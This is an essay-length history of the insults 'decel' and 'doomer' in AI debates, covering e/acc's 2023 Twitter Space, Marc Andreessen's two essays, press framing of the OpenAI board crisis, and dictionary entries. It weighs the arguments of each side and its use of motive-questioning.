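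The transcript's wording is approximate. The note-taker puts question marks by some speakers' names, guesses at a few words and leaves sentences unfinished, and some passages read like summaries. Short, odd coinages such as "doomercel" are more trustworthy than the wording around them, since a note-taker is unlikely to have invented them.

Beff introduced the word while explaining why e/acc had to be cheerful. There was "so much doomer", he said, adding, "we call it 'decel psyop'". A psyop, or psychological operation, is a military campaign of messages meant to weaken an enemy's will, so he was claiming that people who want to slow technology spread gloom on purpose. His "we" implies that the group was already using the phrase. Later an unidentified speaker asked what policies the decels were proposing, and nobody needed the word explained. Masad used it too, complaining that "the problem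 is the decels", who he said restricted the flow of information.

In Beff's telling, doomers were often victims, while decels were schemers who profited from other people's despair. He said clever people became "completely doomerpilled" from reading too much LessWrong or Yudkowsky, and that he had heard of friends killing themselves. (The suffix "-pilled" comes from the red pill that reveals the truth in *The Matrix*, and online it means converted to a belief.) He had been down a "doomer rabbit hole" himself, brooding on the eventual heat death of the universe. This kind of doomer is close to the cartoon's hopeless young man.

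"Doomercel" combined the two words. Beff warned against giving "doomercel people" control of search engines, social media and ChatGPT, because they would then control what everyone read and how everyone felt. Here he was also targeting people who decided what a chatbot could say, who might never have thought about extinction.

Andreessen used neither word in his recorded remarks. He wondered whether he was a full effective accelerationist, called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist" and argued that society's main problem since the 1970s had been too little change. But he was just as hostile to the people the others called decels. He said that intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford who wanted to plan civilisation's path reminded him of communists. He also told a long story about Lenin, who was an obscure writer until the German government put him on a train to Russia, and drew the moral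 "beware of scribblers". His essays later that year brought the argument to a much larger audience.

Still, bayeslord disavowed violence in e/acc's name, and Beff said that e/accs and EAs went to the same parties and had interesting conversations.

### Why decels supposedly want slowness

Andreessen had just said that when an economy grows, everyone can have more, but when it stagnates, one person can gain only at another's expense, and politics becomes a fight over shares. Beff built his main argument about decels on this point. He said that some people "aren't builders", that they gain little from growth, and that their talent is deciding how to slice up "a limited pie".

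In this argument, new technology threatens such people because it keeps escaping their control. A company they regulate loses its market to one they have never heard of, or somebody leaks a model and thousands of programmers start altering it at home. Beff said that when things accelerate, technology forks away from the parts that these people control. To get power, they therefore need to slow everything down, and they talk about danger in order to do so.

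He then used Fisher to reach the same conclusion. He argued that reducing variance makes a system both slower and easier to control, so "deceleration and vying for control" are "the same goal". The *Notes* had made the more modest claim that central control slows things down. If that is true, somebody who wants control may cause slowness without caring about it, but it does not follow that somebody who wants slowness is after control. By March 2023, Beff had turned an argument about the effects of regulation into an accusation that people who wanted to slow things down were seeking control.

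Masad said that rationalists experiment with how to organise sex and family life, so they lack structure at home and long for a world government to impose it on them. "They want a daddy in control," he said. He gave no example of anyone who had come to worry about AI for this reason.

### What safety advocates had proposed

Some of what the speakers said about policy was accurate. When the unidentified speaker asked what decels were proposing, bayeslord first talked about the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor to effective altruism whose exchange had collapsed in November 2022. Pressed by Masad, bayeslord then said that people had suggested limits on graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and licences for training models or for holding large amounts of data or computing power. Safety advocates had discussed such rules, which all require an authority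 with the power to refuse, so it is fair to describe their proposals as calling for more central control of AI.

The claim is less fair to the many researchers who asked only for tests of powerful models and money for safety research. It also depends on how one reads Nick Bostrom. In early 2022, bayeslord had been alarmed by Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and summarised its recommendation as a "global panopticon" with predictive policing and a world government. (A panopticon is a prison in which one guard can watch every cell.) bayeslord admitted this was "super paraphrasing". Bostrom argues that if some future invention would let a few people destroy civilisation, preventing this would take much stronger policing and global government than exist today, which is different from wanting a police state. Readers may well find his argument frightening, and bayeslord had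 reason to watch who was quoting the paper while Bankman-Fried was spending heavily on American elections.

At the Space, bayeslord said that serious people had no delusions about shutting AI down. Later that month, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and an open letter called for a pause in research beyond the level of GPT-4. Elon Musk, whom Beff had praised at the Space for wanting to "accelerate to the stars", signed the letter. By November, a TechCrunch article had used him as an example of a decel. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) quotes the article, which explains that decels "are still in favor of building new AI tech" and want only to be more careful about it.

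That description fits badly with the argument about the pie. Most safety researchers in Field's survey wanted AGI eventually, and people who want it usually expect it to make the world much richer. They are asking for that wealth to come later, with a smaller chance of dying before it arrives. None of the speakers quoted a safety advocate who wanted to stop growth in order to redistribute existing wealth.

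The speakers also contradicted one another about who the decels were. Masad asked whether anyone could name a rationalist who had built something useful, and bayeslord offered Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Later, Andreessen complained that the people building AI at the big companies were "wrapped up in x-risk" (existential risk) and wanted to lock their models down. If so, some of the people worried about AI were building advanced AI themselves. A control motive is most plausible for those companies, since a licensing system could keep smaller rivals out. But they were also racing to release better models, so they are poor examples of companies trying to slow AI down.

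Andreessen also asked what might lead to violence, and said that someone who literally believed the world was ending would do "anything" to stop it. This worry makes sense only if the believers are sincere, and sincere fear would explain why they want AI to slow down without any secret plan to rule. Some people may be frightened and also enjoy power, but the speakers offered evidence for neither motive.

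Bayeslord joked that if governments regulated matrix multiplication, the arithmetic on which AI models run, an algorithm might sit in phase 3 trials at a cost of a billion dollars. Phase 3 trials do delay medicines, and some patients die waiting. But the effects of a rule and the motives of its designers need separate arguments. An economist can argue that drug regulators demand too much without suggesting that the people who designed the trials hated medicine or wanted to ration it. The same criticism of AI licences would be just as strong without the word "decel".

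The speakers made better arguments when they did not question motives. If only a few companies have powerful models, bayeslord argued, anyone who builds or steals one gains a large advantage over people whose defences have never faced one, whereas releasing models widely lets everybody adapt at about the same speed. This argument addresses misuse, which safety advocates also fear, and it could be right where defenders can adapt quickly. It is less convincing for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because people cannot update their immune systems the way they update software. Beff's evidence for decentralised decisions was weaker. He claimed that American states had found a better Covid policy than China by trying different ones, but he gave no figures and judged the policies by public worry and economic growth, without counting deaths.

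A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* defended Beff against the charge that he was happy for AI to kill everyone. The contributor thought the camps differed mainly over whether markets, left to themselves, make AI behave well. That is a real disagreement, and economists and engineers could find evidence about it. A person can doubt that markets will do this without wanting to run anything.

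### The echo of "incel"

"Incel" is short for "involuntary celibate", and became notorious as the name of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sex. Wiktionary traces the suffix *-cel* to that word and dates it to the late 2010s. Internet users soon attached it to almost anything, as a joke that has nothing to do with romance. A "wordcel" is good with words, and a "theorycel" likes abstract ideas.

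"Decel" could simply be short for "decelerationist", just as engineers shorten "deceleration" to "decel". legost.in's *decel*, an online dictionary entry that reuses Wiktionary's data, states that the noun for a person is a blend with "incel" or was at least influenced by it, but cites no evidence. Pronunciation can't settle the question, because "decel" would sound the same either way.

"Doomercel" is a clearer case. "Doomer" contains no "cel", so somebody must have added it, and Beff was using the word by March 2023. "Safetycel" works the same way. In *E/acc rising*, written just after *Forbes* identified Beff as Verdon, Michelle Santiago Cortés defines it as a name for people who put safety first. She lists it separately from "doomers" and from "decels", whom she describes as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers". She writes that doomers and safetycels gave e/acc the "common enemy" that a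 group identity needs.

The coinages show that accelerationists knew the "-cel" ending and liked it, and anyone who spent time on Twitter in 2023 would probably have heard "incel" in "decel" whether or not its inventor intended it. But the coinages don't show that the speakers were accusing anyone of celibacy. At the Space, Masad complained of almost the opposite, that rationalists were too adventurous about sex and family. The ending more likely suggested a resentful man who spends too much time online. Someone called a "decel" can reply that they don't want AI to slow down, whereas someone called a "safetycel" can only deny an interest in safety.

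## Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023 and the venture capitalists

Marc Andreessen gave the accelerationists' picture of their opponents a much larger audience. He had co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought many people onto the web in the 1990s, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In his recorded remarks at the March 2023 Space, he used neither "doomer" nor "decel". His essay three months later contains "doomer" seven times and "doomerism" once, but never "decel". A second essay, in October, seems to contain neither insult, but it came closer to the accelerationists' theory of who their enemies were.

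### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the public was in a moral panic about AI, like earlier panics about electric light, cars and radio. He wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023). That May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", and Sam Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm.

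Andreessen borrowed an idea from economists who study reform movements to explain who was feeding the panic. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was destroying society. Bootleggers made a fortune selling alcohol illegally because the ban removed their lawful competitors. Andreessen's AI "Baptists" sincerely believe that AI poses an existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His "bootleggers" are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers, who let anyone download and alter their models. He thought the Baptists were naive and that the bootleggers usually won.

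The division is useful as long as a bootlegger is someone who profits from the rule itself, but Andreessen soon widened the definition. He suggested that anybody with a salary or grant for fostering "AI panic" was probably a bootlegger too, and wrote of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers, "They are paid to be doomers". A lecturer who studies AI risk may have a reason to make her subject look important, as every academic does, but she does not own a company that a licensing system would protect. Under the wider definition, anyone who warns about AI is either naive or corrupt, depending on whether they are paid to do it, so none of them could be both well informed and honest.

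### Whom he called doomers

Andreessen never defined "doomer". He first used it for people who think AI will kill everyone, then for people who fear that chatbots will spread hate speech and misinformation, and finally for "automation-kills-jobs doomers", who expect mass unemployment. An economist could hold the last view and think AI is otherwise harmless.

Andreessen agreed that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he thought the scariest prospect was that China would come to dominate the technology, but he called nobody a doomer for fearing either. In the essay, a doomer is roughly a person with a worry about AI that he rejects, so the word is nearly useless for finding out what that person thinks.

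Andreessen also confused two terms from the field in the essay. He wrote that people who fear extinction say "AI safety" and people who worry about social harms say "AI alignment", but the first group had long used "alignment" themselves. Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity" was about humanity's failure to solve alignment. Andreessen asked whose values AI was supposed to be aligned with, compared alignment to the censorship he had seen on social media, and blamed "authoritarian hall monitors". Beff Jezos had complained of a "hallmonitor complex" in March. Readers could easily conclude from this passage that someone trying to stop an AI system from deceiving its makers was trying to control what people say.

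### The comparison with a cult

Andreessen thought that some believers in AI risk were dramatising their own importance and others were doing it for the pay. He said of the most extreme that AI risk had "developed into a cult", with wealthy donors who until recently had included Sam Bankman-Fried. He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will soon transform society, and inserted AI into it in square brackets. He identified the believers as "AI risk doomers", the upheaval as the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that might change the world as AI bans and airstrikes on data centres.

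The definition partly fits people worried about AI. Many of them do expect a sudden transformation, and a small, committed group does much of the worrying. But millenarian believers usually expect the faithful to survive the disaster and enter a purified world, whereas Yudkowsky expects everyone to die, including people who share his fears. Andreessen filled this gap by treating "AI bans" as the purified world and an acknowledgement that the believers had been right as their reward. He described the coming disaster as "AI apocalypse, or its prevention", so his version covers both people who expect a catastrophe and people who expect to stop one. Applied that loosely, the definition could cover most campaigns against a large danger.

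A former peak-oil doomer had already likened his old forums to a doomsday cult in 2006. Critics soon compared the accelerationists to a cult too. Gizmodo described Beff Jezos as a kind of influencer whose followers spread a "gospel of acceleration", and called "cult" an appropriate word for them. Both movements have admired writers, private jargon and a grand story about humanity's future, as do many harmless online groups. These similarities don't help decide which movement's story is true.

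### When companies ask for rules

Andreessen's suspicion of the big AI companies deserves to be taken more seriously than his remarks about cults. Suppose a licence to train a powerful model costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with revenue of $1 billion a year would spend 1 per cent of that on the licence. A start-up that has raised $15 million would spend two-thirds of it, and its investors may decide the model isn't worth training. The large company can therefore support the rule, look responsible and lose some competitors. It may also help write the rule, because officials need advice from people who understand the technology.

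Altman gave grounds for the suspicion at the Senate hearing, where he proposed an agency to license the most capable systems while his own company was building some of them. The New Atlantis reports that some onlookers thought the large laboratories were seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Talk of extinction can also flatter AI companies, because it implies that their products are very powerful. Andreessen advised readers to watch what the people building AI did rather than what they said, and those people were still building it.

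Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. He wrote that the Baptists provide cover for the bootleggers "even when the Baptists are right". A sincere and well-informed safety researcher could push for a licensing law that, once Congress passed it, protected three companies without making their models any safer.

Andreessen's main example, bank reform after the 2008 financial crisis, is weaker than it looks. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress instead passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which did not break them up, and the same banks are now much larger. But they could have grown for reasons other than the Act. The example supports the claim that lobbyists can weaken a reform, which is a reason to watch how lawmakers write AI rules, but it doesn't show that a stronger law would have helped the banks.

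A company's motive also can't settle whether AI is dangerous, since companies can profit from fear of real dangers, as smoke alarm makers do. Andreessen accepted this in principle, writing that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He promised to consider the arguments on their merits and raised two objections to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. He wrote that AI is "math – code – computers" and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and want to kill people. He also asked what observation would prove the believers wrong.

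The toaster objection misses the argument described at the start of this history, which requires a system that plans well towards an objective, whether or not it is alive. The demand for a test is fairer, and people worried about AI ought to be able to name results that would reassure them. But a danger can be real even if no one has tested for it, and Andreessen gave no test that would change his own mind.

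Andreessen then returned to motives, saying he would not "normally" question them. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, pointed out that Andreessen had already called the bootleggers venal. Jacobs doesn't think AI could plausibly kill everyone, but he objected that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill people. His claim that Andreessen only called names was a little unfair, since the two objections above are arguments, though short ones. His criticism of Andreessen's evidence that critics were paid for their opinions was stronger. One of Andreessen's links for critics "paid to attack AI" leads to a Stanford page about a report on AI's progress and risks, which Jacobs read as finding many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

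Motives do matter when people have to take an expert's word. Few senators can check an argument about how a trained system will behave, so it is reasonable for them to discount a warning from someone who would profit if they believed it. For the same reason, they should give extra weight to a warning from someone who gave something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers, and Andreessen's essay links to a news report of his departure. Hinton does not fit well among the bootleggers, and it would be strange to call him naive about neural networks after he spent decades building them.

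The rule also applies to Andreessen, whose firm, a16z, makes money if AI start-ups do well and regulators leave them alone. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, noted that a16z had been one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency and had now found "a new story". Jacobs complained that Andreessen never examined his own interest. His financial interest is a good reason to discount his assurances that AI is safe, but it has no bearing on whether his point about licences is sound.

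### The list of enemies

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published the second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on a16z's website and on Substack. It has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, and Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe". Andreessen (2023) wrote that societies "grow or die", that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that markets and technology together form what Nick Land called the "techno-capital machine". He said he believed in accelerationism, which he defined as deliberately driving technological development forward. Like the founders of e/acc, he dropped Land's bleak view of humanity's place in the process and insisted that the machine "works for us".

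In the June essay he had questioned his opponents' honesty. Now he wrote that the enemies were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He claimed that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for sixty years and listed twelve of the names it went by. The first was "existential risk". The others were sustainability and several related terms from business and the United Nations, the precautionary principle (the rule that people should hold back from an action until they know it is safe), "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth". He traced many of the ideas behind them to communism. Further down, he also named "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as enemies. The artist Ben Grosser kept that line in a version of the manifesto in which he blacked out most of the text.

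Andreessen's attack on a vague phrase like "social responsibility" can be read as an objection to how people use the term, not to caution itself. That reading is harder to believe for the precautionary principle, which he separately named as an enemy and called "deeply immoral", or for a list that puts the possible death of everyone alive next to corporate reporting standards.

The manifesto spread the category behind "decel" without using the word. In March, Beff had called the gloom about technology a "decel psyop", and Andreessen's "demoralization campaign" is the same idea without the slang. A reader could finish the manifesto believing that AI safety researchers, content moderators and advocates of degrowth were all working for one cause. Those people may not agree about anything, but the essay put them in one group for a much wider public than the accelerationists had reached. 404 Media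 connected this grouping with the accelerationists' division of the world into themselves and the decels. It also noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

Some readers welcomed the manifesto's list of enemies. In the post *Marc Andreessen* on the forum Scanalyst, an admirer who agreed with nearly everything in the manifesto wrote that Andreessen "clearly identifies the enemy". Others thought the list spoiled the essay. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) treated most of the text as a familiar defence of technology but complained that he "jumps the shark" near the end.

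### The lives lost to delay

The manifesto's most famous claim is about AI and medicine. Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that a death is "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but people stopped that AI from being built. His examples of causes of death that AI could fix were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

Part of this is hard to dispute. If a program would find tumours that doctors miss, and a rule delays it for a year, some people die who would have lived. Safety advocates should count those people. But Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked whether anyone wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The open letter of March 2023 covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which a program that reads scans need not be. Andreessen could reply that general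 systems may one day find cures that narrow programs can't, but he would then need to show that the general systems are worth their risks.

Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If, to use invented figures, advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If a year of extra safety work lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8.3 million lives on average, given a population of 8.3 billion, and the delay would be slightly better. If the safety work lowered the chance by only half as much, the delay would be worse. People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about the two assumed figures, which nobody has measured.

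Andreessen didn't need the calculation, because he thought AI would not kill everyone and so saw only the harm in waiting. That makes his conclusion understandable, but "murder" is still the wrong word, because murder requires an intention to kill. Someone who supports a pause because she fears that AI will kill her children intends nearly the opposite. If causing deaths by a mistaken policy were murder, people who rushed a dangerous system into use would be guilty of it too.

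### Investors and founders who joined in

By the end of July 2023, Business Insider was reporting that technology leaders had begun to add "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Andreessen and Garry Tan of Y Combinator had both done so. The New Atlantis later listed other well-known people whose attention the movement had caught, including Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill. It reports that some people on its list put "e/acc" beside their names but does not identify them.

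Having "e/acc" in a profile is thin evidence of what someone believes. It might mean that the person agrees with the *Notes* of 2022, or only that they like building things and are tired of hearing that technology is bad. It doesn't show that they called anyone a decel. There are few dated examples from 2023 of investors other than Andreessen using either insult, and he seems to have used only "doomer" in an essay. Amjad Masad, a founder of Replit, had complained about "the decels" in March. Investors may have used both words constantly in private or in posts that are now hard to find, but the surviving evidence supports only the claim that several prominent ones publicly took the accelerationists' side.

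"Decel", a word for timid people who stood in the way of AI, would have appealed to venture capitalists even if they had never thought about extinction. The New Atlantis suggests that the typical decel in the technology industry would be an employee of one of its largest companies, chasing promotions instead of making history. Venture capitalists make their living by backing people who leave such jobs. Their business had also suffered as start-up funding fell from its peak, and AI was the most promising part of it.

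Andreessen could reach people who would never have joined a late-night audio conversation. After the June essay he discussed its message on the podcasts of Thompson, Lex Fridman and Sam Harris, as AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reported, and with a partner at his firm on a16z's own show. When the manifesto came out, the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had already invited him to a forum on AI to be held eight days later. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) observed that the AI safety debate was splitting between people who wanted a pause or heavy restrictions and optimists who opposed limits, and that both sides thought AI would decide civilisation's fate. Many academic critics belonged to neither side and dismissed the whole quarrel as "AI hype". Andreessen's June essay had already called some people who shared these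 critics' concerns doomers.

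## The OpenAI board crisis and the words in the press and the dictionary

A month after Andreessen published his manifesto, a fight over who should run OpenAI introduced the accelerationists' vocabulary to people who had never heard of the movement. On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board did not need investors' approval because OpenAI had started as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in solidarity. Investors and some employees spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, but on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. The next day Microsoft, which had put more than $10 billion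 into OpenAI, announced that Altman and some of his colleagues would join it. Helfrich reported in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* that more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave unless Altman returned. He was back in the job within days, with a reshaped board.

### An explanation before the facts

The board did not say what Altman had been less than candid about. That same evening, some accelerationists blamed AI safety advocates. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that about eight hours after the dismissal, an AI entrepreneur called Christian Lewis described it on X (formerly Twitter) as "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". On Saturday Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and reposted a thread that originated with Matt Parlmer, the founder of a company in Michigan. Parlmer told "doomer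 people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt". Beff Jezos replied that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert, and told his followers to make sure their own boards were friendly to e/acc.

This guess had some basis. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and there were already rumours that the board thought Altman was selling new products too quickly. But a director's friends and beliefs do not show why she made a particular decision, and the board had complained about Altman's honesty.

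Reporters were covering the story while the board said very little, and the accelerationists' posts were publicly available to quote. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, acknowledged that the exact reason was still not public, but wrote that several reports pointed to worries about AI's dangers and that OpenAI's structure had contained an "accelerationist vs. doomer" tension before the crisis. He illustrated Silicon Valley's view with quotes from Andreessen, Parlmer, Beff Jezos and the investor David Sacks, who all disliked the board's actions, and quoted no one from the other side. He also named Elon Musk as the leader of the doomers, although Beff had praised Musk that March for wanting to accelerate.

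The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* divided Silicon Valley into "doomers", who think that unchecked AI is an existential risk and therefore want stricter regulation, and "boomers", who play down that fear and want AI to develop faster. The article called the board's reasons unclear, but presented the crisis as the most dramatic sign so far of this divide. It counted Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was worth $25 billion and was building rival chatbots, among the doomers. It placed Yann LeCun with the boomers, describing him as apparently sympathetic to the accelerationists because he had argued for lighter regulation.

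The Economist also thought money explained part of the split. It said doomers tended to be rich companies that had moved early and kept their models private, while boomers tended to be smaller companies that were catching up and preferred open-source software. Venture capitalists may have liked open source because it helped the start-ups they had backed. This is close to Andreessen's story about Baptists and bootleggers, except that it includes the investors' own interest. It is a reasonable account of why companies lobby as they do, though The Economist noted that Meta did not fit, since it was very large and released its models openly.

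This explains the dismissal poorly. A company that wants regulation to protect its lead has no reason to fire its chief executive and risk losing nearly all its staff to Microsoft. The article used "doomer" both for people who fear extinction and for companies that would profit from regulation, and the directors could at most have been doomers in the first sense.

The two words still spread quickly. On 20 November, The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* repeated The Economist's division for South Korean readers. In an American radio segment carried by LAist, the host Michel Martin credited the magazine with both terms and explained that she did not mean baby boomers. Dazed, a culture magazine, ran a guide with the heading "What is an AI doomer, exactly?"

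Crikey, an Australian news site, remarked that with little information available, analysts had "defaulted to context", including the fight between technology's optimists and its doomers. In Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*, Cory Doctorow called the debate between the two movements "genuinely absurd" and said only that it was "allegedly" at the centre of the drama. But he too wrote that effective altruists are doomers, which would include donors who give only to buy mosquito nets.

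### What the directors and the lawyers said later

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and found that the dismissal did not come from concern about product safety or "the pace of development". They also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. That is hard to reconcile with Beff's account of a takeover planned long in advance. The review concluded that the directors had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", as Fortune (2024) reported.

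Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, gave her reasons on a podcast that May. She said that he had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases had lied to it outright. For example, she said nobody had told the board about the release of ChatGPT beforehand, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. She also said that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In her account, the dispute reached a crisis after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him, Fortune (2024) reported. Altman had earlier denied trying to manipulate the board, though he admitted he had sometimes been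 "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it.

Safety did play some part in the dispute. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, also criticised OpenAI's governance in The Economist. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) summarised them as arguing that concerns about AI safety had made the dismissal necessary. OpenAI's new directors disputed this and pointed to WilmerHale's findings. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, complained publicly the same month that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had not been on the board.

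These accounts can be reconciled. The board of a company making powerful AI needs truthful information from its chief executive, whether it fears extinction, discrimination or financial scandal. Directors who thought they weren't getting it could dismiss him for the sake of safety without wanting AI to slow down. Someone familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part. The main worry, according to this source, was that Altman was gathering power and escaping oversight, which could endanger conventional aims such as ensuring that OpenAI's technology did not worsen injustice.

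None of these accounts is neutral. OpenAI published the summary of a review of its own affairs, Toner was defending her own decision, and Dodds's source was anonymous. But the accounts come from people with opposed interests, and they agree that the directors no longer trusted Altman. None supports the accelerationists' claim that doomers had seized the company to stop AI. Yet in 2024 Prospect still introduced the crisis as a clash between two schools of thought, with "doomers" on OpenAI's board.

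### "Decel" goes from a technology site to a dictionary

"Decel" was already in use outside the accelerationists' circle. By 4 October 2023 Noahpinion had a post entitled "Don't be a decel", and in the comments a reader defended people who warn about AI. The reader pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Altman and Amodei had all compared AI's worst risks with pandemics or nuclear war. The reader disliked decels but did not think Hinton was one, and wrote that carelessness about real dangers "isn't 'owning the decels'" but behaving as childishly and destructively as decels do.

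On 20 November, three days after Altman's dismissal, the start-up news site TechCrunch published the explainer that used Musk as an example of a decel. It noted that decels are often part of the technology world themselves. It treated them as a group with a position, which was much gentler than anything Beff had said about them.

On 1 December *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. Its reporter had a forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of the two voices, and the magazine defended naming him as in the public interest. Verdon confirmed his identity and began promoting his start-up, Extropic. Several writers who thought his ideas dangerous still condemned *Forbes* for naming him. After the article, other journalists could write about a physicist with a company rather than an account with a cartoonish name.

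Nine days later the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described the movement for a general readership in *The Automation Race*. He wrote of its "shared scorn for the people they call 'decels' and 'doomers'", and explained that the words covered people who worry about AI's safety and regulators who want to slow it down. He had first heard of e/acc about a year earlier and dismissed it as a fringe novelty, but now he reported on a nightclub party of several hundred people and warnings from officials in Washington. The conversations on Twitter had also grown, and The Free Press reported that they drew up to 10,000 listeners.

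Other December articles also reported the contempt behind the words. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres wrote that accelerationists "denigrate" cautious people with both words and that "decel" was presumably a play on "incel". At the end of the month, Fortune (2023) described decels as people the movement believed were hindering progress, with advocates of slower AI as "a favorite target". These writers gave "decel" somewhat different meanings, but all made clear that it was an unfriendly word used by accelerationists.

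On 29 July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary included "decel" in a blog post of new words, along with "slop" (bad AI-generated content) and "e/acc". The post defined a decel as someone who expects rapid progress in AI and other new technologies to do serious harm and wants people to slow it down deliberately. It quoted TechCrunch's passage about Musk as an example, and did not note that the word is an insult.

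The definition loses the insult's tone, most obviously, but it also reverses its accusation. In the March 2023 conversation on Twitter, Beff claimed that decels talked about danger because they wanted control, and that slowing the technology was their way of getting it. Cambridge Dictionary defines a decel as someone who believes the technology is dangerous and wants it to slow down for that reason. People who used the insult were denying that this belief was sincere. Oddly, the post does mention a motive in its example sentence for "e/acc", which is that many accelerationists would profit from faster technology.

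In some ways the new definition is an improvement, because anyone can check whether it fits. It excludes Ines, the hospital manager who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and wants medical AI sooner, and a researcher who puts it at 60 per cent but opposes a slowdown. An accelerationist might have called both of them decels, along with an employee who decides what a chatbot may say. TechCrunch's example fits the definition less neatly. The people who signed the open letter of March 2023, including Musk, asked for a pause, but the quoted article ends by saying that decels "just want to be more careful", and a company can be more careful without slowing down if it hires more people to test its models.

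The entry could have marked "decel" as disapproving, since dictionaries have labels for such words and Truthdig had, seven months earlier, described the contempt it expressed. Without a label, someone learning English could take "decel" for the ordinary name of a school of thought and unintentionally insult a safety researcher. A short definition does have to concentrate on what a word refers to, though, and by 2024 some journalists were using "decel" descriptively. The post shows that the word had left its original circle, but not how many people used it.

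### "Doomer" above sympathetic articles

Headline writers used "doomer" for people who were taken seriously in the articles underneath. In August 2025 *The Atlantic* published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025). The headline is a joke at the doomers' expense, but the subheading partly supports them, calling the industry's "apocalyptic voices" more panicked and also "harder to dismiss".

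That December *MIT Technology Review* ran Garrison Lovely's "The AI doomers feel undeterred" in a package about exaggerated claims for AI, which also included *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025). Many people had found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing that summer, and Trump administration officials were saying that the doomers had been wrong. Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety to see whether they had changed their minds. They included Hinton, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Toner, by then a former director of OpenAI.

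Lovely opened with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer", as an excerpt in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* shows. He wrote that many of these people would be more likely to describe themselves as "advocates for AI ...", but he mentioned their preferred name only once and used "doomer" for the rest of the introduction. He meant it kindly enough, and defined the group by its belief that AI is an existential risk, without requiring members to assign that risk any particular probability.

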